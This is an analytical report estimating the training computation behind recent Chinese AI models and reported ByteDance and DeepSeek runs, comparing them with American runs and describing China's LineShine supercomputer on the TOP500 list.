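All the models in the next table are mixture-of-experts models, except perhaps the latest Doubao, whose design is unknown. Such a model contains many sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only a few for each token, so its total number of parameters is a poor measure of the computation needed to train it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token.

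| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Number of chips | FLOP | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Strong: both formulas agree |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | unknown | 3.0 × 10^24 | Good: parameters and tokens disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | unknown | 2.5 × 10^24 | Good: technical report |
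| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | unknown | 9.7 × 10^24 | Good: technical report |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | over 50,000 | about 1.0 × 10^25 | Fair: model card and launch post |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | unknown | unknown | 2.2 × 10^25 if 35 trillion tokens | Weak: tokens assumed |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2026 | 6 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown | Active parameters only |
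| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 18 billion | unknown | unknown | unknown | Active parameters only |
| Latest Doubao | 2026 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | None |

The figures for Kimi K2 come from InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025).

V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as V3, according to the parameter and token counts in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If DeepSeek used its chips as efficiently as it did for V3, it would have needed about 7.9 million H800-hours, or 33 days on 10,000 chips. Which chips DeepSeek actually used is less certain. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, Tech Buzz China, 2026) cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training. That could mean post-training, which needs less computation than pre-training. A leaked transcript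 of DeepSeek's meeting with investors also does not make clear which chips were used.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Moonshot released the model, so outsiders can check its structure, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) did from the configuration file. But they can't tell from the released model how many tokens it was trained on. Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the minimum for LongCat-2.0, and estimated that training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula 6 × active parameters × tokens gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the same inputs.

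Training K3 would have passed 10^25 FLOP with 16 trillion tokens, barely more than Moonshot used for K2. Developers have been using more data, so K3 almost certainly passed that level. With 50 trillion tokens, it would have taken 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) lists the active parameters of two smaller Qwen and GLM models, made by Alibaba and Z.ai. Both are too small to be candidates for the largest run. GLM-5.3-Flash would need 93 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would need 278 trillion. Larger models in these families, such as Qwen3.8 Max and GLM-5.2, probably took more computation to train, but how much is unclear. Press reports are the only evidence that ByteDance, which makes Doubao, is working on a model with 10 trillion parameters.

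### LongCat-2.0 and its cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips

Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) describes it as the largest model so far to complete its full training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is that Chinese developers still rarely pre-train large models on domestic chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at an AI conference in Shanghai, found that leading developers still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they used through partners abroad.

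Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion training tokens. Those figures imply at least 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese news report on the launch, 杨 (2026), *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives more than 30 trillion tokens, which would lower the minimum to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion because the model uses fewer for easy tokens, but the formula needs only the average.

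The launch post doesn't name the manufacturer of the chips Meituan used, as Nugraha (2026) points out in *LongCat 2.0*, but other details suggest it was Huawei. According to 杨, Meituan's engineers had to handle errors in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips.

The chip model is harder to establish. Meituan wrote that its accelerators had much less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham takes this to rule out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, which has 112 to 144. That leaves the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip from another company.

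Meituan may instead have counted each 910C as two accelerators, because the chip contains two logic dies. Each die has 64 gigabytes if they share the memory equally, and the cluster would then have had about 25,000 910Cs. Meituan also grouped the chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines. With eight chips per machine, a full superpod would have 384 chips, as many as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which is built from 910Cs.

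According to 杨, the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day when it was running steadily. With 48 billion parameters and six operations per parameter for each token, a trillion tokens a day takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, an average speed of 3.3 EFLOPS. The table compares this speed with the peak speed of each possible cluster.

| Assumed hardware | Combined 16-bit peak | Utilisation at a trillion tokens a day |
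|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Ascend 910Bs | 14–20 EFLOPS | 17–24% |
| 25,000 Ascend 910Cs, each counted as two accelerators | 19–20 EFLOPS | 17–18% |
| 50,000 Ascend 910Cs | 38–40 EFLOPS | 8–9% |

All three cases are physically possible. The first two have about the same computing power, so the result hardly depends on which of them is right.

Cunningham assumed 30% utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for a run of its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. He also assumed that the cluster made progress 40–75% of the time, because chips fail and engineers have to restart the run. His central estimate is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Under the same assumptions, but with the full range of speeds for the 910B, the run could have taken between 26 and 69 days.

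The model card mentions "millions of accelerator-days", which suggests at least two million. A somewhat longer run than Cunningham's fits this better. At exactly a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days without interruptions. If training progressed 75% of the time, the run would take 47 days and 2.3 million accelerator-days.

Meituan's earlier model makes the claimed training pace more believable. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training that model on more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days, about two thirds of the claimed daily rate.

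Nugraha writes that Meituan has published no technical paper on LongCat-2.0. Meituan's launch post also gives conflicting sizes for the cluster. One sentence mentions over 50,000 accelerators, and a later one mentions tens of thousands of superpods of up to 48 machines each. The second description is almost certainly a mistake, because it would mean millions of chips, more than all the domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count.

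The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* quotes Meituan as saying that it can now train large models on "domestic computing clusters". Nugraha's other point, that the launch post mentions only "alternative hardware platforms" and never calls the chips Chinese, is therefore a weak objection.

More seriously, Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took, what utilisation it achieved or how often chips failed. It says it cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilisation 1.5 times, but it doesn't give the starting values, so outsiders can't compare the cluster's efficiency with an Nvidia cluster's. Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but outsiders can't check this.

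The run is better evidence that Huawei's older chips can train large models than that its Atlas 950 SuperPoDs can, because the Ascend 950 chips in the SuperPoDs have more memory than the chips Meituan described. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reports the analyst TP Huang's argument that the run "put to rest any concerns" about whether the SuperPoDs could train large models, but that conclusion goes too far.

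Cunningham considers Meituan's account feasible and consistent. The token count, daily pace and number of chips fit together, though all three figures come from Meituan. The cluster equals about 17,000 to 19,000 H100e, around 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips in China. Nugraha quotes a commenter who called it tiny by American standards. But at a trillion tokens a day, it could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a year, ten times as much as the LongCat-2.0 run.

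Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DTs could complete a run the size of K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in about five days.

### Estimating undisclosed runs from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch AI estimates the training computation from the model's scores on standard tests. For each test, its analysts fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training computation is known, then use the curve to find the computation that corresponds to this model's score. The final estimate is the median across the tests.

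Newer models get higher scores from the same amount of training computation, so Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which raise their scores by doing more computation when they answer.

Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true value for one known model at a time and estimating it from the others. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Its estimates for the three Chinese models it lists as examples were all too high.

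| Model | True FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times |

Three models are too few to prove that the method is biased. But it would overestimate the computation used by any developer whose models score unusually well for the computation spent on them, and a company short of chips has a strong reason to be efficient.

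Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which ends around mid-2025, has 33 entries. Four are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and Z.ai's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus. For all but GLM-4-Plus, Epoch AI estimated the compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and it rates these estimates as high-precision. Another 22 models may exceed 10^25 FLOP, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

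GLM-4-Plus has the highest estimate of the four, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it comes from benchmark scores and is probably too high. A run of that size would cost about $94 million at the midpoints of the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume. Z.ai spent $216 million on rented computing for all its research and development in the year to mid-2025, so the run would equal 43% of that total. If the estimate were too high by a factor of about two, as the estimates were for the three Chinese models in the test, the true figure would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

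Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips, using 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. LongCat-2.0's record run used about the same amount of computation, although LongCat-2.0 has far more total parameters.

### Comparison with the largest American runs

The next table combines Epoch AI's estimates with the figures calculated above. The American models are Grok-3 (xAI), Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) and GPT-4.5 (OpenAI).

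| Model | Country | FLOP | Size of Grok-3's run relative to this one | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | United States | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1 | High |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 times | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | United States | 6.4 × 10^25 | 7 times | Low |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 3.6 × 10^25 | 13 times | Low, probably too high |
| Doubao-pro | China | 2.5 × 10^25 | 18 times | High |
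| Kimi K3 | China | 2.2 × 10^25 | 21 times | Low, tokens assumed |
| GLM-4 | China | 1.2 × 10^25 | 38 times | High |
| Pangu Ultra | China | 1.1 × 10^25 | 42 times | High |
| LongCat-2.0 | China | 1.0 × 10^25 | 46 times | Fair |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 9.7 × 10^24 | 47 times | Good |

The comparison favours China because the Chinese models date from mid-2026 and the American ones from mid-2025 or earlier. American developers have since built much larger data centres. However, ByteDance and Alibaba may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

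Earlier data from a separate Epoch AI analysis, covering models released up to January 2025, showed the gap widening. The computation used to train the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold a year since 2018 for the largest models from other countries. More recently, DeepSeek's largest run tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, while Moonshot's grew about sevenfold in a year if K3 used 35 trillion tokens.

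China's total stock of chips doesn't explain the gap. If all 1.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count for the mainland ran together at 30% utilisation, they would finish the LongCat-2.0 run in about five hours and the Grok-3 run in ten days. In practice, the chips belong to many owners and can't all be used for one run.

Chinese models trail American ones by much less in capability than in training computation. Epoch AI's index of benchmark results shows Chinese models trailing by seven months on average since 2023, and by 14 months at most. With non-Chinese runs growing 4.8-fold a year, seven months corresponds to a factor of 2.5 in computation and 14 months to a factor of about 6. Grok-3's run exceeded the largest Chinese ones by a much larger factor. Chinese developers may get more from each FLOP, and the size of the pre-training run doesn't include some of the work behind their models.

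### What the final run leaves out

The run that produces a released model is only a small part of the computation needed to develop it. Companies also test designs on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much this adds for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

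They took the FLOP used to train each company's released models from Epoch AI's database and converted it into the cost of renting H800s at $1.50 to $3 an hour. They then divided that cost by the company's total spending on computing for research and development. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share of final runs | Cost of final runs |
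|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu's 90% interval for that model's cost is $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share would be 12.2%. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns, so the true total is probably larger.

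These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP could be higher. Chips often stand idle between experiments, so research may get fewer operations per dollar than a final run. Dividing the K3 estimate by 12–23% would give 1.0 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP for all of Moonshot's research, but the true figure could be well below that because of the idle time. The calculation also assumes that Moonshot divides its spending as the other two companies do.

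**Reinforcement learning** is a part of post-training in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Its use has grown far beyond the small amount of post-training in DeepSeek-V3, which took 0.2% of the disclosed GPU hours. For V4, DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

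According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot similarly trained nine teacher models for K3, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and combined them into one model. During training and evaluation, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can safely run programs.

The formula based on training tokens leaves out most of this work. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, while learning from it takes the full six. Calculating the total requires knowing how many tokens the models generated, including those in discarded attempts.

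Extra post-training can matter more than a large difference in pre-training. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same design and size. DeepSeek says the update substantially outperforms the preview version of V4-Pro on several tests, although V4-Pro took about four times as much computation to pre-train.

**Distillation from other companies' models.** A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, in which case the developer's own total doesn't include the computation that produced the stronger model. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by the American company Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, that would be 65 billion tokens, or 0.2% of V4-Pro's training data. Even a small amount of such data could save a developer many experiments, because the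 answers show what a stronger model does.

Companies that learn from others in this way should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their computing for final training runs. MiniMax's share fits that pattern, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

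## Larger training runs known from press reports and leaks

ByteDance may be preparing a far larger training run than any Chinese developer has documented. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. The reports don't include the details needed to calculate the run's total compute, but 10^26 FLOP is plausible.

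### ByteDance's reported model

A day before the Financial Times story, 陈 and 高 (2026) published the first account, *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*, as an exclusive in the Chinese outlet LatePost. They reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. The plan was at an early stage and might never lead to a release. Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, had fallen behind Z.ai and Moonshot in coding and hoped to take the lead with a model several times larger than its rivals'. A person close to Seed compared the strategy to a gamble.

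The Financial Times' sources said pre-training had already begun. This stage typically lasts three to six months, according to Palyekar's Reuters summary. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to its questions.

According to 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026), one source also said that ByteDance would settle the model's exact size later. Developers normally fix the size before pre-training starts, but ByteDance may have been training smaller test versions in August, which would explain the discrepancy. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) still described the plan as early-stage on 20 August.

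None of these accounts gives the number of active parameters, the amount of training data, the chips or the location. The figure of about 30,000 GPUs used below is only an assumption, because none of them supports it.

*字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that Zhu Wenjia, a manager at Seed, said on 3 December that the next model had to be significantly larger, but gave no number. Zhu did not say whether pre-training was under way. If it began around the start of August, it would end between November and February. ByteDance pre-trained its 2025 model Seed-OSS on Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* reports that the company plans larger runs on next-generation Chinese chips. Those runs are still only planned, so any run that began in August more likely used Nvidia chips.

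### Why total parameters don't give the size of a run

The amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, and LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use about 3%. At 3%, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 300 billion active ones.

The amount of data is just as uncertain. Zhu cited industry guesses that leading American developers pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies do. LongCat-2.0 used about 35 trillion. The table applies the usual formula to several combinations.

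| Model | Active parameters | 35 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, 3% active | 150 billion | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 10 trillion, 3% active | 300 billion | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 10 trillion, 3.7% active | 370 billion | 7.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| 10 trillion, all active | 10 trillion | 2.1 × 10^27 | 6.0 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |

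The last row shows the mistake of putting total parameters into the formula, which inflates the result 33-fold for a model with 3% active.

The formula also leaves out the computation needed to produce the data. Zhu said at least half of the 200 trillion tokens were probably synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote them, and that 100 trillion usable tokens might require generating 1,000 trillion. Generating that many with a model that has V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token, would take about 10^26 FLOP, ten times the computation of V4-Pro's pre-training.

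### What 30,000 chips could do

Suppose ByteDance used 30,000 H100-class chips for 120 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak:

30,000 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 40% × 10.4 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 12 times the LongCat-2.0 run and a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. It would be enough to train a model with 300 billion active parameters on 68 trillion tokens. The next table changes one input at a time, except in the last two rows.

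| Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 30,000 H100-class chips, 40% utilisation, 120 days | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 15,000 chips | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 60,000 chips | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 20% utilisation | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 55% utilisation | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| 180 days | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Nvidia B200s | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Ascend 910Cs | about 10^26 |
| 15,000 H100-class chips, 20%, 90 days | 2.3 × 10^25 |
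| 60,000 H100-class chips, 55%, 180 days | 5.1 × 10^26 |

The lowest result is about the size of Kimi K3's run, and the highest is slightly larger than Grok-3's. The 55% figure comes from ByteDance, which says its MegaScale training system, built in 2023, exceeded it (钛媒体, *字节公开AGI自研路线*, 2026). That figure is probably too high for a large mixture-of-experts model, since DeepSeek-V3 reached only a third of the 16-bit peak.

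ByteDance could probably spare 30,000 chips, since public reports credited it with about 300,000 of the H100's generation at the end of 2024. Money is also unlikely to be the obstacle, since Bloomberg reported in May that managers were considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027.

Moonshot used 20,000 Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier*, which doesn't name the source or the type of chip. If they were H100-class chips running at 30% utilisation, they could have done the estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 43 days. The chip count is therefore believable, but we can't work out from it how much data Moonshot used, because in 90 days the same chips could have trained K3 on 74 trillion tokens instead of the assumed 35 trillion.

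### The leaked DeepSeek transcript

In July 2026 a 42-page transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, speaking to investors spread on Chinese social media. 姚 (2026) describes the file in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. According to the file's notes, the recording dates from 20 May and the transcript from 16 July. Software transcribed almost four hours of audio, and an AI model edited the text without marking who was speaking. Names and numbers may be wrong, according to the notes. 姚 could not find the original audio.

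The meeting very probably took place. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek confirmed the meeting and called the contents authentic. Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek had paused a further funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. But the investor confirmed the contents only in general, not each number, and DeepSeek has not confirmed any of the numbers.

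In the transcript, Liang puts DeepSeek's computing capacity at about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* interprets these as H100s. According to the summary by Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, this is about a tenth of what the leading American developers have. Huxiu's short description of the same article attributes the 20,000 chips to all of China, which can't be right.

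Liang also says that this capacity supports only models with tens of billions of parameters, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). He must mean active parameters, because V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. At 30% utilisation, 20,000 H100s could perform 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, almost five times the V4-Pro run. But DeepSeek also needs chips for experiments and serving users.

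The most disputed claim is Liang's statement that DeepSeek was allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham tested this four-to-one rate by comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's GB300 in several ways.

| What is compared | Ascend 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Estimated inference output | 2.9–3.3 |
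| Peak arithmetic speed | about 5 |
| Estimated output in large training runs | 8–10 |

A ratio of four to one is reasonable for inference. In training, 16,000 of Huawei's chips would do the work of only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. The training ratio comes from Cunningham's model, not from a side-by-side test of the chips.

At the speed per chip that Cunningham assumes for a larger cluster of Ascend 950DTs, 16,000 of them would take about five months to do a training run the size of K3's and two months to do one the size of V4-Pro's. DeepSeek could therefore pre-train a model like V4-Pro on its Huawei chips, but only by using all of them for two months.

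The chips are better suited to serving users. Cunningham expects the 16,000 chips to process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if most requests go to the smaller V4-Flash. He estimates demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The chips could handle most or all of that, along with much of the company's post-training.

### The largest run one site could hold

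Huawei's Horinger campus, the best-documented large site in China, gives a rough upper limit on the size of a training run on Chinese soil. Epoch AI used the site's cooling equipment to estimate its speed at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, which is 8.0 × 10^19 at 16 bits, or 81,000 H100e. The campus could perform 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation.

The next table makes the same calculation for other sites. The Johor figure assumes that Oracle completes its largest reported cluster for ByteDance.

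| Site | H100e | FLOP in 90 days at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, largest building | 40,000 | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Horinger, whole campus | 81,000 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| VNET, Ulanqab (owner and chips uncertain) | 123,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Oracle and ByteDance, Johor (if completed) | 625,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

Huawei is unlikely to use all of Horinger for a single run, because it would have to clear every other job from the campus for three months. The chips are also spread across three buildings in two zones and are a mix of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. In a tightly linked run, the faster chips would wait for the slower ones unless engineers gave the faster ones more work.

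Breakdowns would lower the limit further. If training progressed only 40–75% of the time, as Cunningham assumed for LongCat-2.0's much smaller cluster, the campus could perform between 0.7 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster would have almost the same limit on the size of a training run as Horinger. ByteDance could do a far larger run in Johor, unless the American rule on remote access prevents it. However, some of the chips there will serve users instead of training models.

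### Training across several sites

Combining sites for one training run would raise these limits. If the distance between them didn't slow the computation, Horinger and Ulanqab together could perform 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about as much as it took to train Grok-3.

China built the Future Network Test Facility partly for this purpose. It opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities by optical fibre over 2,000 km. Chinese media say that its linked data centres reach 98% of the efficiency of a single one, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. The facility's director, Liu Yunjie, said that each training step for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes about 16 seconds on the network and would take over 20 seconds longer without it.

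Liu's other example casts doubt on this. His team sent 72 terabytes of telescope data in just under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. At 16 bits each, the updates for 200 billion parameters total 400 gigabytes and would take 32 seconds to send at that speed, twice as long as the whole step. The network would need faster links, or the sites would have to compress their updates or exchange them less often.

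Introl gives no model, number of chips or finished run for the 98% figure. Using different chips at different sites would be harder still, because each maker has its own software and number formats. Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone in China training one model on chips from several makers. Separate sites can more easily share the work that supports a training run, such as experiments and generating synthetic data.

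### How strong the evidence is for each run

1. **Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips.** The model is public, and the number of chips fits its estimated size. The number itself has no named source.
2. **A ByteDance model with more than 5 trillion parameters.** LatePost and the Financial Times both reported plans on at least this scale, and Zhu has since confirmed that the next model should be much larger.
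3. **A ByteDance model with 10 trillion parameters, already in pre-training.** This rests on the Financial Times' anonymous sources, and LatePost described the project as still under discussion a day earlier.
4. **A large run spread over several Chinese cities.** The evidence consists of claims about a network's performance, with no model to show for it.

The DeepSeek transcript is better supported than the ByteDance reports because an investor vouched for it, but it describes the company's chips, not a new training run. Knowing the number of active parameters and training tokens would be enough to replace the ByteDance illustration with an estimate, even if the company never disclosed its chips.

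## The largest supercomputer runs

LineShine, in Shenzhen, is the world's fastest supercomputer by the usual scientific benchmark. It reached 2.198 EFLOPS at FP64 in June 2026 and still led the TOP500 list in November. The benchmark run took about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Outsiders can calculate the size of some scientific runs on Chinese supercomputers. Those runs were smaller than the benchmark run, although most used nearly a whole machine.

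### What the TOP500 measures

The TOP500 comes out every June and November and ranks computers by their score on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that generates a large set of linear equations with random coefficients and solves it at FP64. The standard method takes about 2/3 × n³ operations to solve n equations with n unknowns, and the score is that number divided by the running time. Owners usually choose a problem that nearly fills the machine's memory, because larger problems keep the processors busier.

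HPL mostly multiplies large matrices, which lets a processor use each number many times after reading it from memory. Machines therefore come much closer to their peak speed on HPL than in most scientific work. The companion benchmark HPCG is closer to a typical simulation. Nearly all the coefficients in its equations are zero, so processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Another companion, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of the arithmetic at low precision and then refine the answer, which makes it a better guide to AI work.

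Owners run the benchmarks themselves and choose whether to submit the results, and many of the largest AI clusters are missing from the list.

### Why China stopped submitting its largest machines

Before LineShine, the last Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 list was Sunway TaihuLight, in 2017. Accounts differ on when China stopped taking part. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) dates the last submission to 2019, while Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China stopped entering its fastest systems around 2021. The Express Tribune (2026) called LineShine the country's first listing in three years. Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026), a blog post on the conference where LineShine debuted, dates the absence from 2016, the year TaihuLight entered the list. Some of these dates probably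 refer to the largest machines and others to any Chinese entry, since companies and universities could keep submitting smaller systems.

The main reason was fear of American sanctions. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. At the conference, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood concluded that any Chinese centre that appeared in the ranking lost access to American processors.

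The match doesn't prove that the ranking caused the sanctions, because the US government had other ways to learn about large computing centres. But if Chinese officials believed that it did, they would have had a reason to withhold results. TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra has long said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit results.

Submitting a result was less risky for LineShine because its main components are Chinese designs, so new sanctions would do it little damage. Dongarra heard on a visit to China that the designers had built it without government money and therefore felt free to submit a result. Lockwood heard that they had to fight officials for permission, and he notes that nobody has named the sponsor. This single entry is therefore weak evidence that China has changed its policy. In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no other large new system from China.

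### LineShine's result

LineShine has no GPUs. Each of its nodes, or servers, has two 304-core LX2 processors running at 1.55 GHz. Lockwood worked out that a core performs 128 FP64 operations per cycle, which gives 60.3 trillion operations per second for a processor and 120.6 trillion for a node. The Shenzhen centre hasn't named the chip's designer, but Tom's Hardware reports that Jon Peddie Research attributed the design to Huawei.

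The table compares the five machines that reached at least 1 EFLOPS on HPL. The HPL and power figures come from TOP500 (2026), and most other benchmark results from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Machine | Country | HPL (EFLOPS) | FP64 peak (EFLOPS) | Share of peak | HPL-MxP (EFLOPS) | HPCG (PFLOPS) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 7.92 | 22.0 | 42.2 MW |
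| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 16.7 | 17.4 | 29.7 MW |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 11.4 | 14.1 | 24.6 MW |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 11.6 | 5.6 | 38.7 MW |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | – | – | 15.8 MW |

LineShine leads El Capitan despite having a lower theoretical peak, because it achieved a larger share of that peak. It also leads on HPCG, though it reaches less than 1% of its peak speed there. On HPL-MxP, it is less than half as fast as El Capitan.

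Lockwood gives the length of the HPL run as 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours:

2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s × 16,181 seconds ≈ 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The running time is believable because the problem it implies would fit in main memory. By the formula for HPL, that many operations would solve a system of about 37.6 million equations. At eight bytes per coefficient, the system would take up 11.3 petabytes, and the nodes that ran the benchmark have 11.6 petabytes of main memory.

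DeepSeek-V3's training took about 90 times as many operations, but much of it used 8-bit precision. An FP64 operation needs far more circuitry than an 8-bit one, so the gap in hardware required is smaller than the gap in FLOP.

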